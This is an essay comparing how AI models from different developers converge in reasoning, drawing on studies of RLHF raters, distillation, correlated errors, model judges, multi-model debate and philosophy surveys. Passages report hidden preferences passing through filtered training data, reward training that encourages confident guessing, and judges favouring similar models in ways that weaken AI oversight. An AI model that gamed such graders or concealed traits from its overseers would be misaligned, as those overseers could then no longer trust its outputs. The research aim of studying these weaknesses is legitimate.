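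Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a Bosnian summary of a Forbes investigation, reports that the experts who produce such datasets define how a model should think and which answers it should prefer. A philosophy rubric sold to several developers would give their models the same reasoning standard. However, the reported products are for subjects such as programming, finance, law and medicine, and there is no public evidence that a philosophy rubric has been sold to several developers.

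Vendors recruit philosophers. In the job advertisement *PhD Student / Graduate*, Mercor offers $40 to $45 an hour to people with doctorates in philosophy, English, linguistics and related fields. They write ideal answers, revise a model's responses, and vary prompts slightly to teach it fine differences in reasoning. The client is an unnamed "leading AI lab". Applicants for Mercor's *Philosophy PhD Assessment Specialist* role need excellent written English and a command of formal logic and of canonical texts "across traditions". That last requirement could bring in some variety, though requiring excellent English limits it. The advertisements don't show how many philosophers Mercor hired or whose models their work went into.

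Less specialised raters can also form a fairly uniform group. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes the Guardian's report on GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates answers for Google. Workers there said the company had built a team of almost 2,000 better-paid raters, most of them in the United States and working in English.

The philosophers on the developers' own staff have similar backgrounds too. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, studied at New York University and Oxford, according to Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today's Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026). Carlsmith now works with her on Claude's character. At Google DeepMind, Iason Gabriel came from Oxford and Henry Shevlin from Cambridge. It is unclear how many philosophers the developers employ. The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes a "haemorrhaging"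 of university departments in Hindustan Times' *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*, a reprint from The Economist. Brian Leiter calls this nonsense in Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026), since there are still far more philosophy PhDs than jobs. Benjamin Sutherland, who wrote about the trend for The Economist, said in KALW's *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (2026) that he couldn't get good figures, but that the philosophers seem to be in senior positions and write the models' constitutions. Even a few people in such positions could have a large effect on the models.

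### How ratings become a habit of argument

In a common form of post-training, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score. It sets the scores so that the gap between two answers predicts how often raters prefer one to the other. Then the developer trains the main model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the idealised case where this training runs to its best possible result,

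new odds = old odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

The old and new odds are how much more likely the model is to give one type of answer than another, before and after training. The raters' odds are how much more often raters prefer the first type, and β (beta) is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose people ask about a contested moral question, and the model can either survey the main positions evenly or argue for a conclusion. In this invented example, raters prefer the survey 70 per cent of the time (odds of 7 to 3), perhaps because it seems fairer and is harder to fault. With β at 0.25, ideal training multiplies the model's odds of giving a survey by (7/3)⁴, or about 30. A model that gave surveys half the time before training now gives them 97 per cent of the time, and a rival's model that started at 20 per cent ends at 88. Real training stops short of this ideal, but the effect is general.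 A mild preference among raters can lead a model to give the preferred kind of answer almost every time, and two models that began far apart can end up close together if similar people rate them.

A model's habit of surveying the positions on a question becomes a reasoning standard when the model treats disagreement among educated people as reason enough not to reach a conclusion. Given the pig argument, such a model would describe the case for each side and stop without assessing how much weight the contrary intuition deserves.

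Raters who share the ratio of 20 prefer answers that reject the pig argument, so their ratings can also reinforce the ratio directly. A rating applies to the whole answer and doesn't record a reason. Training therefore makes every part of the preferred answer more likely, including the step from "this is counterintuitive" to "some premise must be false". The model may then take the same step with arguments that the rater never saw. There is some evidence for the general mechanism, since researchers have traced some biases in models' moral judgments to post-training.

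Dai worries that a model might learn to do good philosophy during pretraining, then lose the ability in post-training, as training with human ratings rewards arguments for looking good to the user. He thinks people do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognise good philosophy, so they might not notice the loss. Even if the ability survived, they might not know which prompts would bring it out. A reader objected that a competent AI with the right aims would detect that its philosophy was weak, try to improve it, and avoid irreversible choices in the meantime. But a model whose training had also taught it to mistake persuasive arguments for good ones would have trouble detecting the weakness.

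Post-training can cause forgetting. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, found that training one model on human feedback made it markedly worse at standard language tasks. The model was small even for 2023, at about 3 billion parameters, and the tasks were not philosophical. Inspecting Intelligence's *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate* suggests that later training may suppress a model's variety of ideas more than delete it, since repeated sampling or a different prompt recovers some of it. It proposes comparing versions of one model from before and after each type of training, but its author knows of nobody who has done so for philosophy. Dai's worry is therefore untested. If he is right, and rival developers train for the approval of similar people, their models may have lost similar abilities.

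### Models that learn from other models

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many prompts and trains its own model to imitate them. ChinaTalk gives the example of a Chinese lab that asks GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable for slide decks and trains on the results, which costs much less than building a training environment. Developers also train models to imitate reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that earlier models wrote out. According to Inspecting Intelligence, a model has probably had this kind of training even before its own reinforcement learning begins.

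Distillation can pass on a reasoning standard through the visible content of the teacher's answers. Suppose the teacher writes ten thousand answers about ethics that all treat a strong contrary intuition as nearly decisive. The student learns to do the same, whatever base model it started from. Filtering the answers for mistakes wouldn't help much, because each one reads like sensible moral reasoning. Something similar can happen without deliberate distillation, when people post AI-written text on the web and developers later collect it for pretraining. Developers have not disclosed how much of their current data comes from either route.

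In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers from its output, then trained a copy of the original model on what was left. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent, although its training data never mentioned owls.

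The explanation depends on the two models starting with the same internal settings, the values that training adjusts. Giving the teacher its preference is like moving those settings slightly in one direction, which also changes the numbers it writes in ways that people can't see. When a student with the same starting point learns to reproduce the numbers, its settings move in roughly the same direction, so it acquires the preference too. In a student with a different starting point, the same numbers correspond to different changes. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. The effect could therefore spread a faulty standard through one developer's models, or among models built on the same openly released base, but it is much less likely to spread one between model families that different developers pretrained separately.

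Other routes may not have this limit. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* notes that a student can acquire a teacher's sentiment towards a target even when other language models that know the target filter the data for it. It also draws on the persona selection model, the hypothesis that training a model to give certain answers teaches it to be the kind of character who would give them. If this is right, a student that imitates another model's answers would take on that model's character more broadly, including how it argues about subjects the data never covered. Slide decks and customer-service replies could then transmit some of a teacher's habits of judgment, though presumably less reliably than thousands of worked moral arguments.

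### The same targets

Developers also train for similar kinds of success. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer. Inspecting Intelligence points out that "I don't know" typically gets the same reward as a wrong answer, so a model with a one-in-ten chance of being right does better to guess. On factual questions about people, OpenAI's o3 made up answers 33 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for its predecessor o1. This training might also teach models to answer open questions as if someone had settled them, although the author knows of no measurement of that. Such an effect would counteract the influence of raters who like balanced surveys, so developers who balance the two pressures differently could produce a confident model and a cautious one.

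Rival developers also aim for high scores on the same tests. Mercor offers philosophers $42.50 per task to write and check multiple-choice questions as a *Philosophy Assessment Specialist*. Each question needs a designated correct answer. Philosophers can supply one for a question about what Kant held or whether an inference is valid. But for a question about how much an intuition about pigs should count, they would have to build a contested standard into the answer key. Unless a test leaves out such questions and measures only scholarship and logic, it rewards every developer's model for adopting the test writer's standard.

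An AI grader has the same problem on a larger scale. It can mark open-ended arguments cheaply, but training against it pulls a model towards the grader's existing beliefs, as Inspecting Intelligence argues. If two developers use graders from the same family, or graders that learned from similar raters, their models will move towards similar beliefs. Developers rarely say enough about their graders for an outsider to tell whether they are using similar ones.

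Developers have published some of the standards they train their models to meet. Anthropic released a 78-page constitution for Claude in January 2026, with Askell leading the work, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its models. Anthropic asks Claude to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other, which is close to the reflective equilibrium that Carlsmith describes. OpenAI tells its models to present contested subjects fairly and without an agenda. These instructions cover reasoning as well as conduct, and any competitor can read them. They may also appear in later models' pretraining data.

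### What pulls the families apart

The developers' guidelines also differ. Sutherland told KALW that a user can hear a deontological structure in Claude's constant references to honesty, meaning that Claude treats some acts as forbidden whatever their results. He contrasts this with consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes. IBM lets business customers of its Granite models choose between values such as individual agency and social harmony, according to the Hindustan Times reprint.

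Differences of this kind are more certain to affect models' verdicts than their methods. Two models might disagree about whether to lie to save a life, while both test every moral principle against intuitions about cases and apply a ratio of 20. A firm commitment to consequentialism could change that ratio, since consequentialists are more used than most to accepting counterintuitive conclusions, but that would depend on how the developer trained the model to hold it.

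Private data also makes models differ. Each developer has its own users' conversations and agreements with partners. According to ChinaTalk, American laboratories may pay four or five times as much for a training product that the vendor will not sell to anyone else. Even then, the vendor keeps what its staff learned, and the exclusive contract doesn't change the standards of the people who wrote the rubrics. Surge AI advertises environments by "the same experts" who did its work for leading laboratories.

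Industry sources cited in Forbes BiH estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia to attract more clients there. Chinese developers can draw on a large body of text in another language, including philosophical traditions that English sources cover thinly, which might make their models the most likely to reason independently. But a different pretraining corpus may do little for that independence if the later training data comes from the same suppliers that American developers use.

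### Facts, style or standards?

One way to separate the causes is to imagine two otherwise similar models that differ in only one cause. If a developer replaced the encyclopedias in its pretraining data, its model would know different facts but would probably still give the intuition about pigs the same weight. Replacing a teacher model that supplied only slide decks would mostly change how the slides look. Tests with agreed answers would likewise affect knowledge and logic far more than the treatment of intuitions.

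If the developer hired raters who reward a well-supported conclusion even when it is unwelcome, or changed its rubric for moral arguments so that a model lost marks for rejecting a conclusion without identifying the faulty premise, training would directly push the model away from the ratio of 20. Distilled reasoning traces, AI graders and published instructions about how to weigh intuitions have a similarly direct influence, because each rewards or demonstrates a way of judging arguments. Pretraining text has an intermediate influence, since it contains the standards by which ordinary people argue but leaves much of the choice among them to later training. Two models pretrained on separate crawls in different languages could therefore still share the ratio of 20 if people with the same philosophical education had marked their answers.

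## Do models from different developers catch one another's mistakes when the answer is known?

On tests with an answer key, a model from one developer catches many of the errors made by another developer's model, though apparently fewer than it would if the two erred independently. Shared mistakes should be common if the models learn from the same sources. The number caught depends on which models are paired, and on whether they answer separately, mark each other's work or talk to each other.

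### How often two models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, covering over 350 models, most of them on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models on a leaderboard, the researchers measured how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. The average was 42 per cent on the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, and 60 per cent on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions. If models picked among the wrong options at random, they would match about 13 per cent of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, and 33 per cent on Helm, where they have four.

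When two models both get a question wrong, they are only a little less likely to pick the same wrong answer if they come from different developers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the rate of matching errors by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Two models of average accuracy that shared neither still matched on roughly 40 per cent of their joint errors. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while more accurate models agreed noticeably more on the questions they missed. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer picked the same wrong option on 99.87 per cent of their joint errors. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between those two, so a user can't always tell from the developers' names whether two models are really separate.

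Kim and colleagues' percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They differ from the correlation ρ, which determines the effective number of checkers and depends on whether the models are wrong on the same questions. If two models make errors independently, but each question has one wrong option that both choose whenever they are wrong, ρ is 0 and the rate is 100 per cent. If they miss exactly the same questions but pick at random among three wrong options, ρ is 1 and the rate is 33 per cent.

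Models that get a yes-or-no question wrong all give the same wrong answer, because there is only one, so the rate is always 100 per cent. Whether to accept the pig argument is a question of this kind. For these questions, the useful figure is how often all the models are wrong. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models were all wrong on 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no items about features of the world's writing systems.

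In a smaller comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. On the 14 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed, they gave the same wrong answer 10 times. About five matches would be expected by chance, given how often each model picks each letter. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4.1 on 6 of the 12 questions they both missed, which could be chance.

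GPT-4.1 was right on about 48 per cent of such questions, so it would have missed about 24 of the 46. Sonnet repeated its wrong answer on 10 of these and gave a different answer, usually the right one, on the other 14 or so. Comparing the two models would therefore have flagged a little over half of GPT-4.1's mistakes. All four models missed six questions, and comparing them would not have shown which of their shared answers were wrong. The sample is tiny, though, and all four models are older than their developers' current flagships.

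### When the answer key is at fault

Ding also notes that a few of the questions appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, shows that such flaws can make models seem to share mistakes. He examined 37 models' answers to the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of those seven cases, the test was at fault, because either the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct.

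Bradley stresses that such cases are exceptional and that most of the official answers are right. But wrong official answers matter more as models improve. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has 20 with a wrong answer in the key, and two models answer all 20 correctly. If each model scores 60 per cent, it has 400 apparent errors, and 5 per cent of them come from the faulty questions. At 95 per cent, it has only 50 apparent errors, and the faulty questions account for 40 per cent. Two excellent models could then seem to share a large part of their errors because both gave correct answers that were marked wrong. This may explain some of the extra agreement among more accurate models, though neither leaderboard analysis measures how much.

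Bradley could find these faults because people can work out the answer to each question again from the facts, whereas philosophy has no answer key to recheck.

The format of a test can also produce agreement. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested 24 models and rotated the answer options. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in the models' right and wrong answers followed the option letters rather than the content. This pattern depended largely on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and little structure remained once he removed the letter effect. Two models that both avoid option D will sometimes pick the same wrong answer without sharing a belief. Ding's estimate of chance agreement allows for such preferences, but a baseline of random choice doesn't.

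### Can a user pick a checker that fails differently?

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to use the way models write to predict which pairs would fail together. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and ran the answers through a file-compression program. The program shortens text by exploiting patterns, so if two answers compress much better together than separately, they share patterns. To isolate the effect of the text's order, they shuffled the bytes in each answer, measured again, and removed the part of the difference between models that the shuffled versions could explain.

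They then gave the models ten unrelated tests and scored all 703 pairs on how often both models gave the same wrong answer. A score of 0 means this happened no more often than expected from the models' error rates and from how often other models chose each wrong option, and 1 is the maximum. The pairs with the most similar patterns averaged 0.167, and those with the most different patterns averaged 0.086. The relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of about −0.22 after allowing for ability and for similarity of meaning, but it had the same sign on all ten tests.

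Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. Pairs whose answers differed most in meaning scored 0.139, and those whose answers differed least scored 0.141, so similarity in meaning alone did not help predict shared errors. If that holds more widely, a user who picks a second model because it seems to say different things may gain little independence. But the method's result depends on correcting the compression measure for shuffled text. Without that correction, the measure showed a slight trend in the opposite direction. Tieman and Markou also haven't tested whether a group of models chosen by their measure gives better answers.

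Polling more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to these shared errors, though an equal vote also suffers when weaker models outnumber the best one. A user would have had to know the law already to pick out a correct minority from the votes.

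### One model as the judge of another

Developers and researchers often use one model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues show how shared errors distort these grades. They used one model, the judge, to supply the answer key for grading the others. A wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge. Stronger models scored too low because they lost marks for correct answers to questions the judge got wrong.

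Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them, including models from other families. They measured resemblance as

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. With plain yes-or-no answers from two equally accurate models, this equals the correlation ρ between their errors. For multiple-choice questions, the measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how probable each model considers each option.

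Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 questions twice, once with answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the nine models that acted as judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, by 51 per cent to 41.

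The judges were open models from 2024, and the effect was smaller for larger judges, so it may be weaker today. But Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, which would make it harder to find a judge whose mistakes are different enough.

Problems with known answers are also where mixing model families helps most clearly. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) had 12 models from four families check each other's solutions. The more a checker's own answers resembled the solver's, the more wrong solutions it accepted. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own work and most from a checker in another family. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that its best cross-model reviewers found 58 per cent of factual errors and 53 per cent of inconsistencies, compared with 48 and 37 per cent for a baseline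 review method. They also found slightly more errors in computer code, but raised so many false alarms that the baseline did better overall.

Goel and colleagues found a similar advantage in training. A strong model trained on a weaker model's answers improved more when the two models were dissimilar, presumably because the weaker model's answers contained information that the stronger one lacked.

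### Does debate correct a shared mistake?

In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. This could expose an error, whereas a vote would only count how many models made it. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with three open models, running each debate between three copies of the same model. As a control, the same copies reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's.

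Debate improved accuracy by about one percentage point over an initial vote for two of the models, and by less for the third. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than in the control. By the end of longer debates, the three copies were equivalent to little more than one independent voter. Batra and colleagues also interrupted the models after they had read the others' messages but before they had written any reasoning. For one model, 65 per cent of the changes of answer had already happened by then, compared with 22 per cent in the control. In those cases the reasoning that followed may have justified the decision rather than produced it, so a reader could easily overestimate how much the model had deliberated.

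Copies of one model are especially likely to share errors, but *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that groups of different models also frequently converged on wrong answers, and that accuracy often fell over successive rounds of debate. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reviewed 100 failed debates by hand and attributed 65 of the failures to models reinforcing each other's false assumptions. In another 17, the right answer came up during the debate but wasn't chosen in the final decision. These figures don't show how often debate fails, because the review covered only failures.

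More capable models are better at resisting a mistaken group. In the logic puzzles of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), when models started out as part of a wrong consensus, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34 per cent of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for a smaller Gemini model. Even the higher rates are modest for puzzles whose answers anyone can check, though newer models may do better.

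*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave some of the models in a group misleading information before a debate. With one misinformed model, debate was never significantly better than a vote among models with the same information, and on an ethics test it was worse for all three models tried. Debate was better only when most of the group had been misled, probably because the minority can give its reasons in a debate, while a vote follows the majority.

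Models also converge, in a different way, when they talk at length without a question to settle. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had groups of three models talk freely for up to 1,000 rounds. The vocabulary kept growing, but the content soon stopped moving away from its starting point, and it covered a narrower range than Reddit discussions matched by topic and length. None of the 13 remedies the researchers tried, including mixing model families, reliably broadened the content while keeping it coherent.

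The models had no task to get wrong, so this isn't evidence that they converged on the same errors. Different models also kept to partly different areas. DeepSeek-V3, for example, shifted over time towards collectivist themes, and Microsoft's Phi-4 towards individualist ones. A single model that kept responding to its own output levelled off in much the same way, so social pressure isn't needed to explain the effect. The result is still a reason not to count on a long exchange between models to produce an objection that none raised early on, even if the wording keeps changing.

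### From answer keys to philosophy

Some tests come closer to philosophy because they compare models with human judgment instead of an answer key. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, asked 15 models from five developers to vote on 885 propositions, mostly about economic policy, that a panel of leading economists had already voted on. A model matched the panel if it picked the economists' most common answer on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The best model matched 65 per cent of the time and the worst 45 per cent.

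The models did worse where the economists were divided. Their answers seemed to get worse on more recent propositions, but about three-quarters of that trend disappeared once Gürdal and Torul controlled for how much the experts disagreed and how often they were uncertain. On some of the most contested topics, the models matched the economists less than 40 per cent of the time while reporting high confidence. Philosophers are divided on most of the questions that matter here, which suggests that models may be less dependable in philosophy than they are on settled facts.

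However, the scoring may produce part of the decline. If 40 per cent of the economists agree with a proposition and the rest are split among the other answers, a model that gives one of those other answers counts as wrong, even if it has the better argument. The audit shows that models are worse at matching expert opinion when experts agree less, but not that they reason worse about contested questions.

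The models' explanations also shared a slant. In 13 of the 15 models, they were closer to the views of market-oriented economists than to those of economists who favour more intervention, even after controls for the content of the question. One would expect such a slant across five developers' models if the models had learned to weigh economic arguments in similar ways. But without independent knowledge of which economists are right, the slant isn't evidence of a shared error.

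Kim and colleagues ran into the same difficulty on a smaller scale when they asked 20 models to rate how well job applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions. This time they calculated how strongly two models' differences from a human's ratings were correlated. For models from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. But if the human had rated a résumé too harshly, two accurate models would both have rated it higher, and this would have counted as a shared error. The same ambiguity would arise if a philosopher marked models' arguments.

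The size of these effects can't be carried over to philosophy. People who write multiple-choice tests invent tempting wrong options, which makes models more likely to pick the same one, and an open-ended argument has no equivalent of a preference for certain answer letters. The tendency of judges to favour models like themselves seems more likely to carry over. It arises because a judge marks an answer by what it would have said, and a model judging the pig argument has even less to go on besides its own view.

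In philosophy, mixed groups of models should still catch slips fairly easily, but method errors are harder to find, because the techniques that made groups of models more reliable needed some source of better information. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) reports that debates suffered less from shared misconceptions when the models could consult earlier debates and gave more weight to participants estimated to be more reliable. In philosophy, estimating reliability would depend on somebody's judgment of which models had reasoned well. Likewise, the groups where debate helped a misled majority included a minority that had not been misled, and there is no such minority in a group that shares a method error.

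## Do models from different developers give the same answers to philosophical questions?

The PhilPapers Survey records in detail how far philosophers disagree, though there is no authoritative list of correct answers to philosophical questions. In late 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the survey, and 1,785 of them, or 23 per cent, completed it. They invited faculty members in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Each person received at least 50 of the survey's 100 questions, which came almost entirely from the analytic tradition.

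Most of them agree on a few questions, but they split more often. About 80 per cent accept or lean towards the view that there is a world outside our minds and that we can know about it. When asked whether one should push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people, however, 56 per cent said no, 22 per cent said yes, and the rest gave some other answer. Forty-eight per cent thought that eating meat is permissible in ordinary circumstances, while 27 per cent endorsed vegetarianism and 18 per cent veganism.

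Newcomb's problem divided them even more evenly. Thirty-nine per cent would take both boxes, 31 per cent would take only the closed one, and 30 per cent gave another answer. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100 and puts $1 million in the closed box only if it expects the player to leave the other box, which holds $1,000. Players who take only the closed box then win $990,000 on average, and players who take both win $11,000. The case for taking both is that the predictor has already either filled the closed box or left it empty, so also taking the second box adds $1,000 either way. Two respondents picked at random would give the same answer only about a third of the time, even if every "other" answer counted as the same.

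The survey also asked which philosophical methods are the most useful or important. Half of the respondents chose intuition-based philosophy, and 29 per cent rejected it. So if AI models all gave roughly the same weight to intuitions, whether high or low, their methods would be more uniform than those of philosophers.

### Models take the survey

David Freeborn, a professor at Northeastern University's London campus, gave the same survey to a variety of AI models. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, which excerpts his blog post, reports that most of the models often agreed on questions that divide philosophers. This was surprising because companies market some of these models, such as Claude and Grok, as ideologically different. The article gives no percentages, so it is hard to tell how strong the agreement was.

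Some of this agreement could arise from how a model turns a divided literature into a single answer. Suppose two models have learned from text that splits over Newcomb's problem in the same proportions as the survey. If each model picked its answer at random in those proportions, the two would agree about a third of the time, as two randomly chosen philosophers would. If each always gave the most common answer, they would agree every time, even if that answer was only somewhat more popular than the others in their training text.

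An older comparison shows signs of this. In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, asked five models how they would answer the questions if they had opinions. DeepSeek-R1 answered that one should divert the trolley in the standard case, that truth is correspondence to the facts, and that vagueness comes from language, which are the most common answers among philosophers. On whether abstract objects such as numbers exist, and on whether aesthetic value is objective, its answers were only three or four percentage points less common than the leading ones.

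But popularity among philosophers can't explain all of Freeborn's results. His models favoured vegetarianism or veganism, although eating meat was the most common single position in the survey. He also notes that their answers tended to match the clusters of belief found among "Bayesian rationalists", who treat good reasoning as revising probabilities, and effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources. He suggests that training data and system prompts (standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything) may be responsible. If so, the models are following part of the public text, or their developers' preferences, rather than the profession as a whole.

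The invented models in the pig argument all tend to dismiss surprising conclusions about animals. Real models with effective altruist leanings might instead accept such conclusions too easily, in which case their agreement would deserve just as much scrutiny.

Freeborn warns against calling these answers beliefs, since a model may be playing a role that the prompt suggests and may change its answer under pressure. He still thinks the surveys capture the positions models express in the kind of conversation most users have with them.

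Earlier studies also found signs of convergence among large models. In May 2023, FAR AI's *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* surveyed models on about 1,400 moral dilemmas, half of them ambiguous, such as whether to tell a white lie. Most models were uncertain about the ambiguous ones, but a few large proprietary models appeared to share a set of clear preferences. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about problems like Newcomb's. Models' attitudes varied a good deal, but the more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory, which recommends taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. All of the models in these studies are now several generations old.

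### Models play philosophers

Researchers sometimes ask a model to answer a survey as particular people would, because this is much cheaper than asking the people. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) tested how well this works for philosophers. They collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers, gave each model a philosopher's workplace, specialisms, and place and date of doctorate, and asked it to answer the PhilPapers questions as that philosopher. They tested two OpenAI models, one from Anthropic and three smaller open models, plus a version of one of these that they had trained further.

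They turned each answer into a number from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept", with "lean against" at 0.25 and "lean toward" at 0.75. They then calculated the variance of these numbers for each question, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer, and averaged the variances over all the questions. To make each average easier to interpret, the last column of the table describes a group with the same variance in which everyone leans one way or the other on a single question.

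| Respondents | Average variance per question | A split with the same variance |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 0.062 | 54 to 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 78 to 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 79 to 21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 87 to 13 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 87 to 13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 88 to 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 88 to 12 |

The philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models' imitations of them. On ten questions, Claude attributed the same view to every philosopher it imitated. The project page by Shi and Haupt has somewhat different figures, 0.071 for the philosophers and 0.020 to 0.040 for the models, but the models' answers still vary less. The figures may differ because the manuscript and the page describe different rules for choosing which answer option to analyse when a question has several.

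These figures measure how much diversity is lost within each model, but they don't directly show whether models from different developers agree. If one model had all 277 philosophers take both of Newcomb's boxes and another had all 277 take only one, each would have zero variance on that question, but the two models would disagree completely.

Missing answers also make the comparison less certain. The philosophers left 80.9 per cent of the possible answers blank. Shi and Haupt think it plausible that philosophers skip questions they haven't thought about much. If so, the human figures come mainly from people with considered views, while the models also had to answer for people who might have had none. The models' data is missing 30 to 64 per cent of answers. The manuscript explains these gaps inconsistently, attributing them to refusals and unreadable answers in one place and to unreadable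 answers alone in another, although Shi and Haupt could read every response from the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Shi and Haupt also set the models to a temperature of 0, so each model always chose its most likely next word. This probably removed some variation, and they list it among the things still to test.

One reason for the lost diversity seems to be stereotyping. GPT-5.1 almost always assigned the "biological view" of personal identity (roughly, that a person is a living organism) to specialists in the philosophy of biology. The correlation was 0.93, whereas the strongest correlation between any specialism and any position in the full human survey was 0.29. The model may have matched the word "biology" in the profile to the word "biological" in the answer. The manuscript of *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* says that such effects partly cause the loss of diversity,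 but the April 2026 abstract claims only that the two are associated.

In one case, models from all five developers exaggerated the same difference between philosophers. Specialists in ancient philosophy are 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason. In the simulations, the gap averaged 69 points, and every model showed a highly significant effect. The correct answer is known here, but the error is about what philosophers think and doesn't involve judging an argument.

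Elsewhere the developers' models differed. In applied ethics, the two OpenAI models had average errors of 0.38 and 0.39 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.24 for Claude. In the philosophy of religion, both OpenAI models averaged 0.38 and Claude averaged 0.19. In logic, all three averaged about 0.4, though they may have made different errors.

Shi and Haupt also trained the small Llama model on real philosophers' answers from an earlier survey, rewarding it for preferring each real answer to its opposite. After this training, the links between its answers to different questions were closer in strength to those in the human data. But the variance of its answers fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions it now gave every philosopher the same answer. Shi and Haupt's possible explanations include too little training data and the possibility that a model trained this way learns a single "correct"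 position instead of a spread of positions. If the second explanation is right, developers would have trouble restoring diversity by hiring more varied raters.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) found similarly exaggerated agreement on a logic problem. Shao used language models to re-create 100 human groups' discussions of a puzzle about testing a rule. Each simulated participant started with the answer a real participant had given before the discussion. In comparisons designed to treat people and models alike, the simulated groups reached full consensus at least 34 percentage points more often than the real ones, and about 44 points more often with reasoning switched on, but their consensus did not indicate that their answers were accurate.

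### A hundred moral scenarios

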